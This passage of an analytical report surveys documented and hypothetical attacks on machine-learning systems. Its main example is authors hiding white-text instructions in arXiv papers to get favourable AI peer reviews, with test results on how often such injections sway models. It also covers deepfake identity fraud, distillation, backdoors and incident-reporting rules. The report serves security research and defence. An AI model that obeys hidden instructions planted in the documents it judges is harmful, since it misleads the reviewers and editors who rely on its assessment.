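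He filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California between October 2020 and December 2021, and the state approved dozens of them. In May 2023 a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud. Because of the court case, the evidence doesn't depend on a security company's claims, which makes this one of the best-documented incidents in ATLAS.

The evidence for the third case is much weaker. In 2024 researchers at Cato Networks found criminals selling ProKYC, a tool that makes fake identity documents and deepfake selfie videos for opening accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges. MITRE's entry describes how a buyer could use the tool but doesn't identify any account opened with it, so the case is at most an observed attempt. Testers at iProov, which sells identity checks, have shown that similar face-swapping can defeat a mobile service's checks.

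Deepfakes require machine learning, but the criminal uses it to produce a convincing face rather than to search for a tiny change that exploits a weakness in one particular classifier. As far as the public accounts show, nobody in these three cases searched for such a change.

### Hidden text in scientific papers

A filter built on a language model has the further weakness that it may follow instructions in the document it is judging, because it receives both the document and its own instructions as text. An author can hide such instructions in white or microscopic type, which people won't notice but software will read. This is prompt injection, and it is also evasion when it makes the filter misjudge the document.

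In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden requests for favourable reviews in their own papers, in case a reviewer asked a chatbot to write the review. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for more examples and found 18 such papers on the preprint server arXiv, one more than Nikkei had. Ten asked only for a positive review, three asked the model to recommend acceptance, and two asked for both. The other three gave a detailed outline of the review they wanted, including trivial weaknesses to mention.

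Eighteen papers is a tiny number for a server that receives thousands every week. Lin found no examples on four other preprint servers and none in published journals. But he searched for particular phrases, so he would have missed differently worded requests. Authors could also have hidden text in the version they submitted for review and removed it before posting the paper publicly. Eighteen is therefore a minimum and can't be used to estimate how common the practice is.

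One author planned to withdraw their paper, while another defended the hidden text as a trap for lazy reviewers who broke the rules against using AI. Lin is surely right to find this excuse unconvincing. A trap needs only an instruction that would expose the reviewer, such as a request to review a different paper. All 18 papers instead contained instructions that would help their authors.

The wording was often nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied it from each other. Some may not have thought hard about whether it would work.

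### Whether the hidden text worked

Nobody has shown that hidden text got any of the 18 papers a better review, so these count only as observed attempts. Researchers have tested similar instructions, with mixed results.

*Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a small test of the kind of hidden request found in arXiv papers, using two papers that ICLR, a leading AI conference, had rejected. The chatbot ignored the instruction to leave out negative points. It wrote a positive review with a very high rating, but it also did so without the hidden text. A screenshot of a glowing AI review therefore doesn't show that hidden text worked, since the model may have rated the original paper just as highly.

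More carefully written instructions worked better. *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper about detecting hidden text, reports that the same researchers later tested 26 rejected papers on four commercial models. Their instructions could reliably change a review's tone, insert chosen words or stop the model from producing a proper review. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) tested simple instructions on real review data and also found a high risk of manipulation.

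Lin cites an experiment in which injected text raised average scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But in his own tests, hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for a negative review or critical comments. A reviewer who asks a chatbot to list a paper's faults may therefore be harder to fool than one who just asks for a review.

Lin also mentions a 98.6% success rate for hidden instructions. The figure appears to come from a study of how to catch reviewers who use AI, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*. The hidden text in that study got models to include a particular citation in their reviews. This is a much smaller request than changing a verdict, so the rate shouldn't be used to predict how often an author could get a better score.

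Wang and colleagues' survey reports that some models are highly vulnerable to hidden instructions while others are much more resistant. It also describes attacks that need no hidden text. In one experiment, researchers repeatedly rewrote papers in response to an AI reviewer's comments while keeping the scientific evidence the same. The attack succeeded 75.1% of the time and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points out of ten. In another experiment, rewriting raised scores by 0.45 points.

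This kind of rewriting resembles a query attack on an image classifier, because the author makes a change, checks the new score and keeps the change if the score improved. It is much harder to police than white text, which software can expose by comparing the text stored in a file with the text visible on the page. A paper reworded to raise its score from an AI reviewer contains nothing hidden. Some rewording also makes a paper clearer, which authors are supposed to do.

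### Real reviews

For hidden text to affect a real decision, someone has to give the paper to a model. One estimate in the survey is that at least 15.8% of ICLR's reviews in 2024 were written with AI assistance. If a paper has three reviewers who decide independently, the chance that at least one of them used AI is:

1 − (1 − 0.158)³ = 0.40

But that 40% is probably much higher than the chance that a model read the paper. Some reviewers use AI only to polish comments they wrote themselves, so the hidden text never reaches the model.

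The AAAI-26 conference removed this uncertainty by giving every paper that entered full review an official AI review, 22,977 in all. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and didn't replace any human reviewer, so a hidden instruction could still have produced a flattering report for senior committee members to read, but it couldn't have directly raised a paper's score.

The best evidence that hidden text works on real reviews comes from conference organisers. The organisers of ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, hid randomly chosen markers in papers to catch reviewers who had agreed not to use language models but gave the papers to one anyway. They checked the results by hand and penalised reviewers. So hidden instructions did affect some real reviews, although the organisers had put them there to enforce the rules. Wang and colleagues conclude that evidence of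 manipulation changing official decisions remains limited.

### Hidden text in malware, CVs and email

The fifth evasion incident in ATLAS is at most an observed attempt. It involves the malware prototype from June 2025 whose instruction to language models failed in Check Point's tests. The program was also unfinished. It gathered files from the victim's computer but displayed them on the screen instead of sending them to anyone. A user in the Netherlands uploaded it to VirusTotal, and nobody has publicly identified its author, who could have been a criminal or someone experimenting.

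Job applicants have tried the same trick on CV-screening software. Lin reports that some have hidden instructions in white text, but he gives no case in which this got someone an interview. An employer would have trouble spotting such a case, since a successful applicant would look like any other candidate on the shortlist.

Phishing emails and malicious software packages would be obvious places to hide similar instructions, because companies increasingly use language models to screen both. ATLAS doesn't yet list an incident of either kind, but it lists several demonstrations in which researchers hid instructions in emails, including EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Those emails targeted an assistant that could search the user's files, whereas an email written to fool a spam filter only has to reach the inbox.

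## What the absence of reported attacks shows

There is no public case of a criminal recovering a model's weights through queries, running membership inference on someone else's model, or planting a backdoor in a published model's weights. Attackers may have easier ways to get what they want, in which case a company can reasonably spend its security budget on preventing phishing and password theft. But they may also be carrying out these attacks without anyone noticing or telling the public, so a company with those priorities may already be a victim.

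### Cheaper ways to the same end

Apruzzese and colleagues treat cybercrime as a business, in which people attack when they expect to gain more than they spend. Attacking what a model has learned is often not worth it. For example, someone who wants a patient to be misdiagnosed could alter a scan to fool the model that reads it. But they would have to break into the hospital's systems to swap the scan, and once inside they could just edit the patient's record.

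In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) also conclude that ordinary hacking is often a more practical way to attack an AI system than a mathematical attack. They assume that the attacker can get into the system, which isn't always true. If a rival's servers are well guarded, querying its model may be easier than breaking in.

Konstantin Berlin of Sophos bet in 2022 that the company would block most published attacks within a few hours if someone used them at scale, and that the attacker would then have to rewrite the tool that generated the files. Battista Biggio, a leading researcher on such attacks, replied that his team had wanted to show that some kinds of detector were insecure and needed improvement, and had never tried to get past a whole antivirus product.

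Apruzzese and colleagues think both men had a point, because Berlin meant mass attacks while researchers often imagine a subtler attacker. Someone who alters one file for one valuable target gives Sophos no pattern to spot, so we can't learn from Berlin's bet whether such attackers exist.

Companies face a similar calculation about defences. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, work out when a company should pay for a "robust" model, meaning one that resists deliberately altered inputs. Robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. If all mistakes cost the same, and training costs nothing extra, the company breaks even when:

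accuracy lost = normal model's accuracy × share of inputs that are attacks

If a normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, a robust model is worth using for the company only if it is at least 94.05% accurate, a loss of no more than 0.95 percentage points.

Real robust models can lose much more accuracy than that. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), an image classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 93.07% with normal training to 82.60% with adversarial training, the standard way to make a model robust. By the formula, that loss would be worthwhile only if more than 11% of inputs were attacks.

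However, the result depends heavily on assuming that all mistakes do equal harm. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the robust model in the 95% example needs only about 86.3% accuracy. Raff and colleagues accept that the difference can be much larger, for instance when a fraudster moves a loan to a country that won't help recover it.

They conclude that most companies don't need robust models yet. For attackers without full knowledge of the target, they rate evasion as realistic, privacy attacks and model theft as solvable by other means, and poisoning as unrealistic. But they used their own judgement to estimate how likely each attack is, so these ratings aren't independent evidence that the attacks are rare.

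### How much silence is worth

A lack of reported cases is weak evidence that an attack isn't in use, unless its use would probably have become public. Suppose criminals use 100 of 200 kinds of attack. If the use of an attack becomes public 90% of the time, 10 of the 100 in use have no public cases, and neither do the 100 that aren't in use. An attack with no public cases then has a 10 in 110 chance of being in use, or about 9%. If use becomes public only 10% of the time, the chance is 90 in 190, or about 47%, which is barely below the original 50%.

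The starting estimate matters too. If p is the chance of use before considering the silence, and q is the chance that use would have become public, then:

chance of use despite silence = p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

Suppose an attack offers so little profit that, before considering reports, the probability that it is in use is only 5%. If an attack in use has a 10% chance of being reported, the absence of reports lowers that probability to about 4.5%. The attack is probably not in use, but the reason for thinking so is almost entirely its low profit.

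The absence of public reports is better evidence that an attack is uncommon than that it has never happened. If each case has a 10% chance of becoming public, a single case will probably stay secret, but there is a 90% chance that at least one of 22 cases will become public. This assumes the cases are independent. If the same gap in monitoring hides all of them, 22 cases may be no easier to find than one.

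### Which attacks a victim would notice

The table ranks the attacks from easiest to hardest for a victim to notice. The order is a judgement, and individual cases will vary.

| Attack | What the victim could notice | Why they might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Spam, fraud or banned pictures getting through | It may be unclear which part of the filter failed |
| Malicious model file | Strange programs and connections, and the file itself | The code can pose as a system process |
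| Distillation | Huge numbers of similar queries | Resellers mix them with other customers' queries |
| Poisoning through user feedback | A burst of false reports, then worse results | Results also change for innocent reasons |
| Poisoning of web data | Odd answers, perhaps months later | They look like ordinary mistakes |
| Backdoor in the weights | Nothing until the trigger appears | The behaviour may look like a bug |
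| Weight recovery from a small model | A few dozen queries | They look like normal use |
| Membership inference | A few queries, or none | The person harmed has no access to the logs |

The attacks near the top cause trouble for the victim directly, while those at the bottom mainly give the attacker a copy or a piece of information. Membership inference comes last because a patient can't see who has queried a hospital's model. If the hospital has published the weights, the attacker can run the test on their own copy of the model, and the hospital won't see the queries either.

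A company that doesn't compare the queries sent to its model could also easily miss an attack. When Eykholt and colleagues attacked their normally trained classifier through queries alone, the attack needed 63 queries on average, many of them nearly identical pictures. A detector that compared each new query with recent ones caught the attacker in 76 of 100 trials. Attackers could almost always escape detection by sending enough harmless queries in between, but that made the attack slower and more expensive. The researchers also reviewed three ATLAS cases in which outsiders could query a model freely, and found no discussion of monitoring or logging in any of them.

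The conclusions therefore differ among the attacks that have no public cases. The lack of reports is almost no evidence that membership inference is rare, so the main reason to think it is rare is that criminals would gain little from it. The main reason to think that extracting the weights of large models is rare is that no one has published a method for doing it. Backdoors are the most worrying because they work, victims would struggle to notice them, and a spy might gain a lot from one.

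### Reasons to report and to keep quiet

Security vendors publish the attacks they find to advertise their products. If vendors that scan for harmful model files stopped reporting such files, that would be decent evidence that the files had become rare. But vendors can report only what their tools detect, so a lack of reports of membership inference is much weaker evidence that it is rare.

AI laboratories also have more reason to publicise some attacks than others. Anthropic's distillation disclosure helped its case for chip controls, but the company would have no similar reason to announce that somebody had identified patients in a model's training data. The public record therefore probably includes a larger share of distillation attacks than of privacy attacks.

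Researchers can publish papers about new weaknesses, but *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) points out that companies rarely describe their defences in detail. An attack that a company blocks may therefore never be reported publicly.

Victims have the most to lose from publicity, because admitting to an attack is embarrassing and may show other criminals what works. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 publicly known AI incidents with companies' filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

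Companies rarely report even incidents already known to the public, so they are unlikely to volunteer ones that nobody has noticed. The low reporting rate doesn't prove concealment, because many of the known incidents weren't attacks and companies have to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important. Companies were much more willing to give general warnings, which covered the relevant kind of risk for 67% of system failures, a category that includes attacks.

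### Reporting duties in 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025).

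The duty covers only serious incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) gives examples from the Act, including a death or serious damage to health, property or the environment, and notes that some people want companies to report near misses as well. Distillation and membership inference seem to fit this definition poorly because they usually cause no such damage. The theft of a leading model's weights is more likely to be reported to the authorities. The Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, says the same developers should protect their models against leaks and cyberattacks.

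Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, have a separate duty to report serious incidents. It has applied since August 2, 2026, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026). But the EU has postponed its main requirements for these systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The duty therefore probably had little effect in 2026.

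The Act also requires companies to keep some logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that six months may be too short to investigate a slow attack. If an attacker plants a backdoor and waits a year to use it, the logs from when it was planted may be gone.

American rules leave large gaps too. The SEC has declined to adopt disclosure rules specifically for AI. California has a law on incidents involving the most advanced models. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of misbehaviour by AI systems themselves, finds the law's definitions so narrow that nearly every incident in the study appears to fall outside them.

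Even if every company complied with the EU's reporting rules, outsiders could infer little more from an absence of public reports, because companies send the required reports to authorities and don't have to publish them.

### Planning for attacks that nobody has seen

People who keep unobserved attacks on security lists can reply that defences take years to build, while attackers can adopt a published method as soon as it benefits them. Evasion research supports the claim that defences take years. Eykholt and colleagues write that after a decade of work, researchers have found little protection for models beyond additional training. But some defences are much quicker to build. OpenAI and Google could block the theft of a model's last layer by changing what their services let customers do.

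Raff and colleagues accept much of this reply. They expect that as companies fix their ordinary security problems, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in. They recommend that every company include robustness in its long-term plans, and that governments, banks and companies whose models other businesses build on start preparing now. Pustozerova and colleagues agree that attackers overwhelmingly prefer methods that take fewer resources, such as phishing, but still want "proactive mitigation" because the rarer attacks could do great damage.

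Distillation is a good test case for how quickly attackers can change their minds. In June 2023, Raff and colleagues called model theft "problematically unrealistic". They asked why a thief wouldn't build a model instead, since a stolen one could never be better than the original. They also argued that copying a translation service with more than 100 languages would mean repeating the attack for over 5,000 language pairs. They kept this assessment in the version published in 2025.

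Once a model's answers became valuable enough, people collected them quickly. Researchers in Shanghai were training on answers from OpenAI's o1 within four months of its release in September 2024, and the huge collection campaigns that Anthropic alleges followed in less than two years.

Raff and colleagues were wrong to compare the theft of a whole product with the cost of building one, because a developer that already has a good model can copy just the skill it lacks, such as coding. Their own review of eight supposedly real-world attacks contained a warning of this. In 2011 Google presented evidence, which Microsoft disputed, that Microsoft's Bing was copying its search results, and this was the only case of the eight to which they raised no objection. However, they were writing about the average company, which doesn't have a model worth sending millions of queries to copy.

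Distillation supports the case for planning ahead, but it was unusually easy to adopt as an attack because AI companies already used it on their own models and needed only access to other developers' models. Membership inference has been public since 2016 with no known criminal use, probably because it still earns attackers so little. An attack's value to attackers may be the better guide to what they will do next. The value of backdoors is probably rising as more companies build products on other developers' models.

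Some precautions take so little effort that they are worth taking without knowing how likely an attack is. Raff and colleagues recommend carefully checking a random sample of a model's decisions. If a company checks 300 and finds no successful attacks, it can be about 95% confident that such attacks affect fewer than 1% of its decisions, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. It would need a much larger sample to find a backdoor whose trigger had appeared only once.
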